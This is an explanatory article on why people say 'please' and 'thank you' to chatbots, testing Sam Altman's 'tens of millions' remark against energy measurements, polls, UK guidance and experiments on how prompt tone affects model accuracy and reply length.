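# Saying please and thank you to chatbots: computing costs and the case for courtesy

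## Altman's remark and why people are polite to chatbots

A chatbot is a product built on a large language model, a program trained on text that writes its reply one piece at a time. Many people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude type "please" and "thank you" to them. People argue about whether this wastes electricity, whether it gets better answers out of the model, and whether anyone has a reason to be courteous to a program. These arguments are older than 2025, but in April of that year a short exchange on the social network X added a dollar figure that people have quoted ever since.

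### The exchange on X

On 15 April 2025 the user @tomieinlove wondered "how much money OpenAI has lost in electricity costs" because people say "please" and "thank you" to its models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, replied the next day, "tens of millions of dollars well spent--you never know". Latin Times (2025) printed both posts.

Altman did not say whether the millions were spent in one year or since ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022, or how anyone had calculated the sum. He also did not say what counts as a polite message. The definition could greatly change the total, since a user who writes "please" in a request would have sent the request anyway. His last three words read most naturally as a joke about machines that may one day remember who was nice to them. Latin Times suggested the same reading, though Altman did not explain the remark.

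Journalists differed on whether to report Altman's remark as a joke. Okemwa, in *Is saying "please and thank you" to ChatGPT worth it?*, wrote that Altman had spoken "jokingly", while Latin Times wrote that he had "revealed" a cost of millions in operational expenses. TRT World's *Saying 'Thank you' to ChatGPT burns through millions* said he "broke the news" of a bill for servers and energy, although @tomieinlove had asked only about electricity. That summer, KTVZ's *Americans, Danes and Swedes are the least polite to AI, survey finds* introduced an opinion poll with Altman's figure and presented it as a plain statement. None of these outlets added a measurement of how much money or electricity courtesy uses. TRT World did give a figure for water, 40 to 50 millilitres for a reply as short as "You are welcome", but its electricity estimate was for ChatGPT as a whole. Judging whether Altman's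 number is plausible requires energy measurements that he did not offer.

### What happens to a polite message

Before a model processes a message, software splits the text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. "Please" is usually one token and "thank you" two. The model keeps no memory of the chat between messages, so each time the user presses "send", the chatbot sends the model the whole conversation so far, including old replies, with the new message at the end. This text is the prompt. Inference, which means running a trained model to produce a reply, has two stages. In the first, prefill, the model processes the entire prompt, many tokens at once. In the second, decode, it writes the reply one token at a time, and the computer has to run the model again for each one. Providers can store and reuse the results of earlier prefill, which avoids much of the repeated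 processing, but they still have to decode each new reply.

The amount of computing that "please" and "thank you" require can vary greatly with where they appear. A "please" inside a request adds about one token to a prompt the user was going to send anyway, and a "thanks" at the start of the next request adds about as little. But a "thank you" sent alone after the answer is a new message, so it sets off a full round of inference. The chatbot submits the conversation to the model again, and the model writes an unneeded reply, typically "you're welcome" and an offer of further help.

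The post on X grouped "please" and "thank you" together, as most pollsters do. British officials have been more careful to separate them. According to InternetUA's *Не дякуйте ШІ* (2026), which relayed a story from Tom's Hardware, the UK government drafted guidance of about 600 words asking civil servants to send chatbots fewer messages and leave out needless phrases, such as a "thank you" after the answer. The government had not approved the draft when the story ran in September 2026.

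### What the polls measured

In the poll that journalists quoted most often after Altman's reply, 67% of American AI users and 71% of British ones said they were polite to AI. Of the polite Americans, 18% said they did it in case of an AI uprising, and the other 82% said that courtesy is simply "nice", whoever is on the other end. Future, the publisher that owns TechRadar, carried out the poll in December 2024 and published it in February 2025, though TRT World called it a February survey. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?* reports a sample of 510 people in the United States and 518 in the United Kingdom. About half of them used AI (51% and 45%), and the politeness figures describe only these users.

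Many stories about Americans being polite to AI in case robots revolt rest on about thirty respondents. If 51% of the 510 Americans surveyed use AI, that is 260 people. About 174 of them are polite, and 18% of those, or about 31 people, cited an uprising as a reason.

Respondents also probably had to pick one of four ready-made statements. Tom's Guide, another Future title, reports in *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* that 20% of users prefer to be direct and 13% see no reason for politeness. Another 55% are polite because they think it is nice, and 12% because they fear a robot uprising. These shares add up to exactly 100%. If so, people who say "please" out of habit, or in the hope of a better answer, had no statement that matched their reason. It is also unclear how many people chose the uprising as a joke.

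Between 13 June and 7 July 2025, the polling company YouGov surveyed more than 12,000 AI users in 17 countries, and KTVZ reported that 43% regularly say "please" or "thank you". Khaleej Times' *'Please, ChatGPT'* put the share at 32.3% in the United States and 55.5% in the United Arab Emirates. The American figure is about half the 67% that Future found roughly six months earlier. The gap is much more likely to come from how the surveys measured politeness than from a change in behaviour, since YouGov counted only people who say these words "always" or "often", while Future's respondents only had to call themselves polite.

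Results can vary as much within a single poll, depending on how strictly the pollster counts politeness. For the training company TripleTen, Talker Research surveyed 2,000 American office workers who use AI and found that 86% say "please" and "thank you" to it, but only 27% do so every time. Some pollsters asked about opinions instead of behaviour. In *Do you think people should be polite to AI chatbots* (2025), YouGov put that question to 3,516 US adults on 30 April 2025, two weeks after Altman's reply, and none of the three answers won a majority.

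The British figures are also hard to reconcile. Ipsos (2025) asked people how often they use polite language, such as "please" and "thank you", with virtual assistants, chatbots or AI tools. Of the 1,807 adults to whom the question applied, 67% answered "always" or "sometimes", 10% "hardly ever" and 14% "never". Ipsos' release, *Nearly one in five give Britons turn to AI for personal advice*, describes the 67% as "three in four", though it is closer to two in three. According to the release, Ipsos interviewed 2,189 people aged 16 to 75 on 18–20 July 2025.

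In February 2026, the greeting-card company Moonpig published a poll of 1,500 UK adults in which just 23% said they thank AI tools for answering requests (IT Brief UK, *Britons now thank AI & satnavs more than colleagues*, 2026). In November, Moore (2026) reported that 70% of Britons say please or thank you when speaking to AI.

These numbers are not directly comparable, so they are poor evidence that British courtesy collapsed over the winter and recovered by the next autumn. Moonpig took its percentage from all adults, including those who never use AI, and asked only about thanks. The 70% in Moore's headline covers people who say either "please" or "thank you", with no indication of how often. Moonpig's question probably comes closest to the case that adds computing costs, a "thank you" sent as a separate message, though a respondent might mean a "thanks" at the start of the next request.

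In November 2026 Cawley (2026), in *Don't get irrit-AI-ted*, reported that a third of US chatbot users have sworn at or insulted one. The figure comes from a company called Searchable, which counted words in real messages, although NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) calls the work a survey. CNews' *Каждый третй пользователь из США ругает и оскорбляет нейросети* (2026) puts the number of messages at 8 million. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, reports that they were anonymised and ran from September 2025 to September 2026. NEWStalk 870 quotes Searchable as saying that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year, and that 19.1 of every 10,000 words were derogatory, or about one in 520.

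Unlike polling, counting messages does not depend on what people will admit, but the result does depend on whose messages the company holds and which words it treats as derogatory. The 33% also includes anyone who lost their temper once in twelve months, even though they may well say "please" every day. Searchable's 33% and Future's 67% add up to 100% only by coincidence, and they do not divide Americans into the rude and the polite. Much of the swearing seems to come from frustration. Searchable attributes 52% of the hostile messages to chatbots that ignored instructions, gave wrong or invented answers, or misunderstood the request. Another 8% followed a refusal or a lecture.

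Polls differ widely on how many people are rude to chatbots. Talker Research's *48% of Americans think you should speak politely to AI* reported that 7% of 2,000 Americans admitted to swearing or being abrupt. Williams's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* cited a survey by Tidio, which sells customer-service chatbots, in which nearly 70% of respondents had sworn at a chatbot. Tidio's figure may be higher because people dealing with a support bot over a billing problem have more reason to swear.

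Measuring a trend requires asking comparable people the same question at different dates, and only Future seems to have tried. It ran its survey twice, three months apart, and the share of polite users rose by 3 percentage points in the United States and 11 in Britain. The later round included about 260 American users, so sampling error alone is about 6 points either way, and the American rise may not be real. The British rise is harder to dismiss. Both rounds came before Altman's reply, so they cannot show whether it changed anyone's habits.

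### Why people do it

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program called ELIZA that imitated a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for keywords and used fixed rules to turn the sentence back into a question. If a user mentioned their mother, the program prompted them to say more about their family, though it had no representation of what a mother is. Weizenbaum later recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges so she could continue in private. The tendency to credit a program with understanding because its output resembles conversation became known as the ELIZA effect. It is a form of anthropomorphism, the attribution of human feelings, intentions or understanding to something that may lack them. Some critics object to courtesy towards chatbots because they think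 it encourages anthropomorphism.

Many people who are polite to chatbots do not believe that the chatbot has feelings to hurt, so the ELIZA effect does not easily explain their politeness. In the Ipsos poll, 64% of respondents disagreed that AI can feel emotion. That group and the group who use polite language are large enough that at least about 400 people must belong to both.

In experiments through the 1990s, Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford University, found that people apply social rules to computers while denying that they do so. They attributed this to habit rather than belief. They argued that a machine that uses language and takes turns provides enough social cues to trigger habits people learned with one another, and that people follow these habits without thinking about what is in front of them.

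People give kinder answers when an interviewer asks about her own performance than when a third party asks about it. In one of these experiments, reported in *Are People Polite to Computers?* (1999), Nass, Youngme Moon and Paul Carney tested whether people treat computers the same way. Thirty participants did a task with a text-based computer and then rated its performance, either on that same computer, on an identical one, or on paper. Those who answered on the same computer gave higher and less varied ratings than either of the other groups. The researchers got the same result with another thirty people and computers that spoke. When asked, participants in this line of research generally insisted that they would never treat a computer like a person.

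The original experiment was small, with thirty people in three groups, and its finding may be out of date. Evelien Heyselaar repeated it for *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023), where CASA stands for "computers are social actors", and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggested that people may respond socially only to technology that is still new to them. Chatbots are newer than desktop computers and give far stronger social cues than a 1990s quiz program, so the theory could still apply to them. If Heyselaar is right, though, people may become less polite to chatbots as they get used to them.

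Some users have reasons other than habit for being polite. In the Ipsos poll, 36% thought that politeness makes a helpful output more likely, 32% that it improves the level of detail and 30% that it improves accuracy. One office worker in the Talker Research poll expected "please" to bring a better response, even to a weak prompt. Another did not want to practise being rude to a robot because "it might carry over" to how they treat people.

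## What a courteous message costs in computing and electricity

A separate "thank you" requires one more round of inference. Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026), three researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models, measured the energy this uses in *Small Talk, Big Impact*. They took 10,000 conversations from a public collection, added a thank-you from the user to the end of each, and ran them through Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They used a single Nvidia H100, a chip common in AI data centres.

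The average reply used 0.245 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 5-watt LED bulb for almost three minutes. The H100 chip used 0.202 Wh, the server's CPU 0.024 Wh and its memory 0.019 Wh. The H100's use typically varied by about half in either direction, and a few replies used far more energy than the rest because the earlier conversation was long or the model wrote a lot.

To separate prefill from decode, the researchers ran each prompt ten times with the reply cut off after one token and ten times with up to 256 tokens, then subtracted the first average from the second. They fitted a formula to the chip's energy use in each stage, for a prompt of s tokens and a reply of g tokens:

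Prefill: 0.0000605s + 0.005 Wh

Decode: 0.00213g + 0.000000287sg − 0.0047 Wh

A token in the reply takes about 35 times as much energy as a token in the prompt. The small term with both s and g is there because the model uses the whole prompt to generate each token of the reply.

Suppose someone ends a short chat with "thank you", bringing the prompt to 500 tokens, and the model replies with 60. Processing the prompt (prefill) takes 0.035 Wh and generating the reply (decode) takes 0.132 Wh, or about 0.17 Wh in all. The reply accounts for nearly four fifths of the energy. By the researchers' timings, the chip processes the prompt in about a fifth of a second and generates the reply in a second and a half.

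Adding "please" to the same prompt uses about 0.00008 Wh, roughly 1/2,000 as much as the separate "thank you", if the reply stays the same length. Reading the extra token takes 0.0000605 Wh, and referring back to it 60 times takes the rest. One extra token in the reply uses as much energy as 29 in the prompt, so if tone changes the length of the reply, as some experiments have found, that effect easily outweighs the energy used by the word itself.

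### From one chip to a commercial service

No large chatbot company runs its models the way Delavande and colleagues ran theirs, and the differences push the figure in both directions.

The figure is too low because the model was small. When the researchers tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, energy use rose steeply with size, partly because the larger models wrote longer replies. Epoch AI, a research group, assumed in early 2025 that GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, used 100 billion parameters for each token. Data centres also use power for cooling and other equipment, so Epoch AI allows up to 1,500 watts for each H100, a chip rated at 700 watts.

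The model also ran at full precision, with each parameter stored as a 32-bit number. Commercial services generally use 16 bits or fewer, which lowers the figure, though not by much here. A companion paper, *Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026), found that shorter numbers cut prefill energy by up to a factor of four in the larger models tested but barely changed the energy used in decode, which accounts for most of the energy used by a "thank you".

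Handling requests one at a time matters much more. The chip spends most of decode moving the model's parameters out of memory, and it can use each load for many conversations at once, a technique called batching. The companion paper reports 0.12 Wh per request for Llama 3.1 8B without batching and 0.0096 Wh with it, on thank-you prompts from the same collection. The researchers describe the 0.12 Wh runs as 16-bit in one passage and 32-bit in another, so a difference in precision may account for some of the saving. They also report 0.0011 Wh when requests arrived exactly half a second apart. This looks too low, because two requests a second at that rate would mean an average draw of 8 watts, and the researchers report that an idle H100 draws about 120 watts.

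The 0.0096 Wh figure is easier to believe because other work gives a similar one. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (Pizzini Cavagna, Proia and colleagues, 2026) fits one formula to measurements of 13 models on H100 chips. Scaling its figures for Llama 3.1 8B to a 50-token reply and a 1,200-token prompt, about the average in the thank-you data, gives roughly 0.007 Wh.

Finally, the Hugging Face team processed every conversation from scratch. Reusing stored prefill work would save about a fifth of the energy in the 500-token example, and more after a long session with a coding assistant. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues consider a typical coding request of 68,000 tokens, 63,000 of them already processed. Reuse removes 93% of the prefill energy but cuts the total only 2.7-fold, because the chip must still read the whole stored conversation for every token it writes. On their figures,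 a 60-token "you're welcome" at the end of such a session would use about 0.37 Wh with no reuse and 0.04 Wh if the service had stored everything before the thanks.

Batching probably matters more than the other factors. When the Hugging Face team served a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters on four H100s with batching, a request took as little as 0.024 Wh, a tenth of their headline figure of 0.245 Wh for a model almost nine times smaller. Epoch AI's estimate of 0.3 Wh for a 500-token reply from GPT-4o also implies a lower figure, about 0.04 Wh for a 60-token reply. A "thank you" to a large commercial chatbot in 2025 therefore probably used a few hundredths of a watt-hour, and 0.245 Wh is more likely too high than too low. A model that reasons at length before it answers could use more.

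### Estimates for an ordinary query

Most published estimates are for an ordinary question, not a "thank you". The best known is 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, which Epoch AI traces to a 2023 calculation by Alex de Vries. That calculation assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output, far more than most people read or write in one exchange. Epoch AI's own estimate is 0.3 Wh. It assumes a shorter reply and a newer chip, the H100, running for about one second per query at an average draw of 1,050 watts. Longer inputs raise the estimate to about 2.5 Wh for a 10,000-token document and almost 40 Wh for a 100,000-token document.

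The companies have since published their own figures. In June 2025 Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 Wh, in an essay that Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI's *Environmental Impact of AI* (2025) says the 3 Wh figure rests on speculation and outdated assumptions. In August 2025 Google Cloud gave 0.24 Wh for the median text prompt in its Gemini apps, though a minority of very long prompts could pull the average well above that. Such figures go out of date quickly. According to Google's *Our approach to energy innovation and AI’s environmental footprint*, the median had fallen 33-fold in twelve months, which implies nearly 8 Wh a year earlier.

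Newer estimates are higher. Epoch AI now gives about 0.6 Wh for a 100-word message to a free chatbot, but this includes a share of the energy spent on developing the model. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate, made without internal data, of up to 40 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-5.

Google's 0.24 Wh is close to the 0.245 Wh for a "thank you" only by coincidence, and does not confirm it. Google's figure is for ordinary prompts on an efficient commercial service, while the 0.245 Wh is for short replies from a small model on a chip that spent most of its time waiting for data from memory.

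### Testing "tens of millions"

At an assumed price of $0.10 per kilowatt-hour, $10 million buys 100 gigawatt-hours of electricity, enough for about 400 billion replies at 0.245 watt-hours each. "Tens of millions" of dollars would pay for at least twice as many.

ChatGPT users were sending about 1 billion messages a day in early 2025, according to Epoch AI, or 365 billion a year. At that rate, $10 million of electricity would have covered more than a year of messages if every one were a bare "thank you". Counting from ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 does little to support Altman's figure. Even if people had sent a billion messages a day since then, the total by the time of his post would have been under 900 billion, and $20 million pays for over 800 billion thank-yous.

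Altman's own figure of 0.34 Wh per message supports the same conclusion. At a billion messages a day, the electricity for all of ChatGPT's replies would have cost about $12 million a year, so the electricity used for courtesy cannot have cost more than that.

Traffic then grew quickly, and by mid-2025 some 700 million people were sending about 18 billion messages a week, or 2.6 billion a day. In June 2026, GMX still reported 2.5 billion a day, alongside an estimated 900 million weekly users. That daily count is probably out of date, because 900 million people sending messages at the mid-2025 rate would send about 3.3 billion a day. At 2.5 billion messages a day, separate thank-yous would still have to make up almost half of all messages to cost $10 million a year. If they made up 1%, which is a guess, the electricity would cost about $220,000 a year. Adding one "please" to every ChatGPT prompt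 for a year would cost about $7,000, or perhaps ten times that on a much larger model.

Altman may have meant more than electricity. Renting an H100 chip costs about $2 an hour, according to Epoch AI. The chip and its share of the data centre use at most 15 cents of electricity in that hour, so most of the cost of serving a reply is hardware. At one second of chip time per query, an ordinary reply costs about 0.06 cents to serve, and running ChatGPT for a year at early-2025 volumes costs about $200 million. Short replies to thank-yous would still have to make up about four fifths of all messages to cost $20 million over the year.

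Tens of millions of dollars is much too high an estimate of what OpenAI would save if its users stopped being polite. The total could reach that level if we counted the full cost of every message that contains a polite word. One message in ten would then be enough, and judging by the polls, the real share could easily be higher. But nearly all of those users would have sent the message anyway, so the full cost of these messages is not a cost of politeness.

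### The UN University estimate

In June 2026, journalists took from a United Nations University report that polite phrases waste a great deal of power. The report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), came from the university's Institute for Water, Environment and Health. In *联合国报告：使用AI时不必过度客套* (roughly, "UN report: no need to be overly polite when using AI"), 王 (2026) wrote that removing phrases such as "thank you" from prompts could cut ChatGPT's energy use by up to 25% and save 87 to 98 GWh a year.

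Both numbers come from a short box in the report about a hypothetical "concise mode" that would shorten exchanges, and neither is about courtesy. Aczel and colleagues call the mode an "illustrative scenario" and never mention "please" or "thank you" in the box. They suppose, without measuring either saving, that it would cut tokens by about 30% in common interactions and energy per query by roughly 25%.

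The total applies the full saving to every prompt. A quarter of 0.42 Wh, the report's figure for an average prompt, is 0.105 Wh. Multiplying that by 16 to 18 billion queries a week and 52 weeks gives 87 to 98 GWh. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion prompts a day, or 17.5 billion a week, so the total covers practically all of its traffic, including prompts that are already short and replies that nobody could shorten by a third.

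Deleting polite words could not directly save anywhere near 25% of the energy. By the Hugging Face formulas, removing three tokens of courtesy from a 500-token prompt with a 500-token reply saves about 0.05%. If every ChatGPT prompt contained three such tokens, removing them would save about 0.2 GWh of the 383 GWh a year that Aczel and colleagues estimate for the whole service. A 25% saving would have to come almost entirely from shorter replies or fewer messages.

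In interviews, Kaveh Madani, who led the study, did make the link to manners. He told journalists that shorter prompts reduce both the model's input and its output, and he warned against idle conversation with chatbots. GMX also quotes him as saying, "We are not saying be rude to your AI." His advice about long, aimless chats fits the measurements well enough, but it hardly applies to a "please" inside a request.

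### The British guidance

The British Government Digital Service's draft page *Using AI ethically and sustainably* advised civil servants to "use as few prompts as possible (you don't need to say thankyou)". That advice applies only to thanks sent as a separate message. The page also told staff to consider a spreadsheet or search engine first and to choose the smallest model that would do the job, such as GPT Instant instead of GPT Thinking.

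The advice not to thank chatbots made headlines, including Haslam's (2026) *UK government tells staff to stop thanking AI chatbots*, but it was probably the least useful advice on the list. If 10,000 officials each sent a separate "thank you" every working day for a year, the replies would use about 540 kilowatt-hours at 0.245 Wh each. That electricity would cost $54 at the price assumed above, and is about a twentieth of what an average American household uses in a year.

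In *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*, Koopman (2026) reported on 1 October that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, had already ordered changes to the guidance. Narayan accepted that energy and running costs matter but wanted equal weight on "encouraging AI adoption and scaling up its use across the public sector". In the new version, officials put more emphasis on checking output for errors and bias and on protecting sensitive information, and less on avoiding unnecessary use. Narayan objected to advice that discouraged staff from using AI, but does not seem to have disputed what a "thank you" costs.

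### Reasoning, images and video

The choice of model affects energy use much more than courtesy does. Reasoning models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and generating those steps takes more energy. BBC Science Focus' *These are the worst ChatGPT prompts for the environment, study claims* describes a German test of 14 open models in which the reasoning models produced up to 50 times the emissions of those that answered concisely. Pizzini Cavagna and colleagues estimate that letting a small Qwen model write about 11,900 tokens instead of 2,048 raises its energy use 25-fold. Its accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems also rises, from 3% to 46%.

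Generating an image uses more energy than most text replies. Aczel and colleagues give 2.9 Wh for a typical AI image, about as much as 12 of the Hugging Face thank-yous. They also say this is 60 times the energy of a short text answer, and 王 repeats that ratio for text questions in general. The ratio holds only for a brief answer from a compact model, which uses about 0.05 Wh. An image uses about seven times as much energy as an average ChatGPT prompt, which their report puts at 0.42 Wh.

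Aczel and colleagues assume that generating a video takes about 90 Wh for a short, fairly efficient clip and 415 Wh for a complex one. The complex clip uses as much electricity as about 1,700 separate thank-yous at 0.245 Wh each, or one a day for more than four and a half years.

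## Whether polite wording changes the answer

In the Ipsos poll, about a third of respondents thought that being polite to AI gets a more helpful or accurate answer. A plausible mechanism is that models learn by predicting human text, where the tone of a question is a clue to the reply. People tend to answer courteous requests with patient explanations and insults with more insults. *Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026) describes polite words as cues that activate different styles of response. The paper attributes this to the stage of training in which developers use human ratings to shape a model's replies, though models are trained on far more human conversation earlier, when they learn from ordinary text.

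Chatbots learn from human writing, which gives a reason to expect tone to change the manner of a reply, such as its warmth or length. There is much less reason to expect tone to change accuracy, and politeness could either raise or lower it, since a blunt question in the training text may come from one expert writing to another. Most experiments have tested accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which a program can mark. Researchers keep the question the same and change only the words around it.

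In an early experiment, *Should We Respect LLMs?* (2024), Yin and colleagues tested models in English, Chinese and Japanese. Impolite prompts often worsened results, extra politeness did not reliably improve them, and the best level of politeness differed between languages. The older models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B performed worse with the rudest prompt, which called the model a scumbag. GPT-4 showed no clear pattern across eight levels of politeness, according to the experiment's figures as quoted in *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2025). It scored 76.5% at the rudest level and 75.8% at the politest, and its worst and best scores (73.9% and 79.1%) came at neighbouring levels in the middle.

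### "Please" against "I order you"

In March 2025, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School ran a more careful test, reported in *Prompting Science Report 1*. They used 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, hard enough that people with PhDs in the subject get about 65% right. Before each question they put either "Please answer the following question" or "I order you to answer the following question". They ran each version 100 times, because a model can answer the same question differently on different tries.

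The researchers then counted how many questions a model got right in all 100 runs, in at least 90, and in at least 51. GPT-4o's scores with the two wordings never differed by more than 4 percentage points, and chance could easily produce gaps of that size. The smaller GPT-4o mini did 6.6 points better with "please" on the 51-run count, but not on the two stricter counts.

Wording made a large difference on some individual questions. On one question, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one wording, and on another, 63 points more often with the other. Swings that large are not due to chance with 100 runs of each version, but they hardly affect the total because they mostly cancel out. The ten largest swings in one direction add up to about 3.2 questions, and the ten largest in the other to about 4.0. The difference is 0.8 of a question out of 198, or 0.4 percentage points.

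On hard questions, the model is probably almost evenly split between two answers, so any small change of wording can change which one it gives. Meincke and colleagues did not compare two equally polite wordings, so the swings may have nothing to do with politeness. Users also cannot exploit the swings without knowing in advance whether politeness will help or hurt on a given question. Leaving out an instruction about the format of the answer had a larger overall effect and lowered GPT-4o's score by 8.6 points on the strictest measure.

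### The claim that rudeness helps

The popular claim that rude prompts get better answers comes largely from a short paper published in October 2025 by Dobariya and Kumar of Pennsylvania State University. They had ChatGPT write fifty multiple-choice questions in subjects such as mathematics, science and history, then gave each question to GPT-4o in five tones. A very polite prompt might begin "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 84.8% for very rude ones.

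The four-point gap amounts to two questions out of fifty. Dobariya and Kumar ran all fifty questions ten times in each tone and compared the scores with a t-test, which compares the difference with the variation between runs. The runs barely varied (every very polite run scored between 80% and 82%), so even a two-question difference was highly significant. But this only shows that GPT-4o would probably produce the gap again on the same fifty questions. Anyone deciding how to talk to a chatbot needs to know whether the gap holds for other questions, and repeating the same fifty doesn't enlarge the sample for that purpose.

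Suppose the rude wording corrected two wrong answers and spoiled no correct ones. If tone made no difference, and each change were equally likely to go either way, both changes would go the same way half the time. The smallest result that would meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance is six changed answers, all in the same direction.

Every prompt, including the insulting ones, contained the sentence "Please answer this multiple-choice question," so the prompts were also less rude than they look. ChatGPT wrote both the questions and the answer key, so a couple of errors in the key could account for a gap this small.

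The result did not hold up when the same researchers repeated the test in February 2026, again with GPT-4o and the same fifty questions. Their second paper, *Mind Your Tone* (Dobariya and Kumar, 2026), reports 82.2% for very polite prompts and 82.6% for very rude ones, so the gap had shrunk to a fifth of a question. Neutral prompts, which had come in the middle the first time, came last at 80.4%, and both very polite and very rude prompts scored significantly better than neutral ones on the t-test. Because the method supported two different rules on the same questions, it does not provide good evidence for either.

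### Threats and flattery

The second paper, published in May 2026, also has a larger experiment. Dobariya and Kumar took 570 questions from a standard exam-style benchmark, ten from each of 57 subjects. They added two extreme tones, flattering the model by telling it that it was never wrong and threatening to destroy it if it failed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over ten runs.

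| Model | Flattering | Very polite | Polite | Neutral | Rude | Very rude | Threatening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.8 | 81.0 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 81.0 | 81.2 | 79.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 78.1 | 80.3 | 81.1 | 82.4 | 79.8 | 78.0 | 71.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 89.8 | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 60.5 | 72.6 | 73.0 | 70.9 | 72.5 | 67.0 | 64.2 |

Ordinary politeness made little difference. Compared with neutral wording, it lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 1.3 points and raised Flash Lite's by 2.1, and neither change was statistically significant. More extreme wording had larger effects. Threats lowered GPT-5 nano's score by 11 points, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's by 10. Both models are small and cheap to run.

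The Flash Lite result is more trustworthy than the one from October 2025. The model gave the same answers in every run, so Dobariya and Kumar compared results question by question instead of run by run. When flattered, the model answered a net 59 fewer of the 570 questions correctly, far more than chance would explain. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored best when threatened, but it answered only seven or eight more questions correctly than with neutral wording, and the significance test again relied on repeated runs.

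Dobariya and Kumar suggest that a prompt's tone switches models between modes of reasoning, so that threats would trigger more reasoning in Gemini 2.5 Flash and safety checks in GPT-5 nano. They call the idea speculative, and their only direct evidence is that Flash Lite's response times varied by up to 40% between tones.

### Reply length

In July 2026 Kumar and Dobariya published another test with the same four models and 570 questions, this time counting tokens as well as correct answers. They wrote new opening phrases of similar length for the seven tones and told the models to reason step by step. Accuracy varied by at most 3 points within any model, but reply length varied much more. The tone with the shortest replies averaged 13% fewer tokens than the tone with the longest for GPT-5 nano, 23% fewer for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 44% fewer for Flash Lite.

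Polite prompts drew longer replies than neutral ones from all four models, by 3% for GPT-4o, 12% for GPT-5 nano, 17% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 80% for Flash Lite. If courtesy caused the extra length, it would increase electricity use.

But the phrases also contain different instructions. The rude one includes a ban on "any extra text", the neutral one a request for "the single letter" of the correct option, and the polite one an instruction to evaluate the question "carefully". A model that follows instructions would write less after the first two and more after the third, regardless of politeness. A cleaner test would use the same instruction with and without "please".

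Kumar and Dobariya found 25 questions that Flash Lite answered correctly after the neutral phrase but incorrectly after the rude one. In about 20 of these, the model chose a plausible wrong option, often after taking a shortcut in its reasoning. The rude phrase also told it to answer "immediately", so haste may explain these errors just as well as rudeness does.

Threats and flattery no longer lowered scores much. GPT-5 nano scored 86.9% under threats and 86.4% with neutral wording, and flattery lowered Flash Lite's score by only 1.4 points. The researchers had changed both the phrases and the instruction to reason, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Either way, the large losses in the earlier experiment depended on its setup.

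Rudeness does not always shorten the output. *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?* (2026) covers models that decide whether search results are relevant. A reasoning model used 120% more reasoning tokens with rude prompts than with neutral ones, and its verdicts agreed least with the reference judgments when the prompts were rude. However, these rude prompts also changed the instructions about how much to explain.

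In that experiment, tone mainly changed how strictly the models judged. A DeepSeek model was lenient when the wording was neutral. Very polite and very rude prompts both made it stricter, which brought its judgments closer to a strict set of reference judgments. Compared with a lenient set, the same change could have looked like worse performance. This may explain some of the conflicting results on grading tasks, but it explains less about results on exam questions that have one correct answer.

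### Differences by subject and language

In *Does Tone Change the Answer?*, Cai, Shen and colleagues (2025) tried opening phrases from the October 2025 experiment on 1,446 questions in six subjects, using GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. They calculated uncertainty across questions instead of across runs, which is better for generalising. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons and better in only five, but most of the gaps were under 2 points.

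Only four of the 54 comparisons in single subjects were statistically significant, all in philosophy or law. Chance would produce two or three. In philosophy, rudeness lowered the scores of GPT-4o mini and Llama by about 3 points each compared with neutral wording, but very polite wording also lowered GPT-4o mini's score by 2 points. When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, most of the effects faded, though rudeness still lowered Llama's humanities score by nearly 2 points. If insulting a model has a general effect, this experiment suggests a small loss rather than the gain that made headlines.

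All of these tests except the one by Yin and colleagues were in English. For *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) collected 22,500 replies from five models to prompts in English, Hindi and Spanish. The prompts were open requests, such as "explain quantum entanglement", written in five styles from friendly to condescending. The researchers report that polite prompts raise the quality of replies by up to 11%.

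That figure appears to reflect the tone of the earlier conversation, and to apply to one model, Llama 3, in English. Llama scored 10.6% higher after a polite exchange than after an impolite one. Among styles of wording the request itself, a plain command such as "Explain quantum entanglement" scored highest in English, averaging 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, and friendly politeness scored lowest at 0.60. In Hindi, the deferential style had the highest average. In Spanish, all five models scored highest with a challenging style that included phrases like "Seriously? You don't already know".

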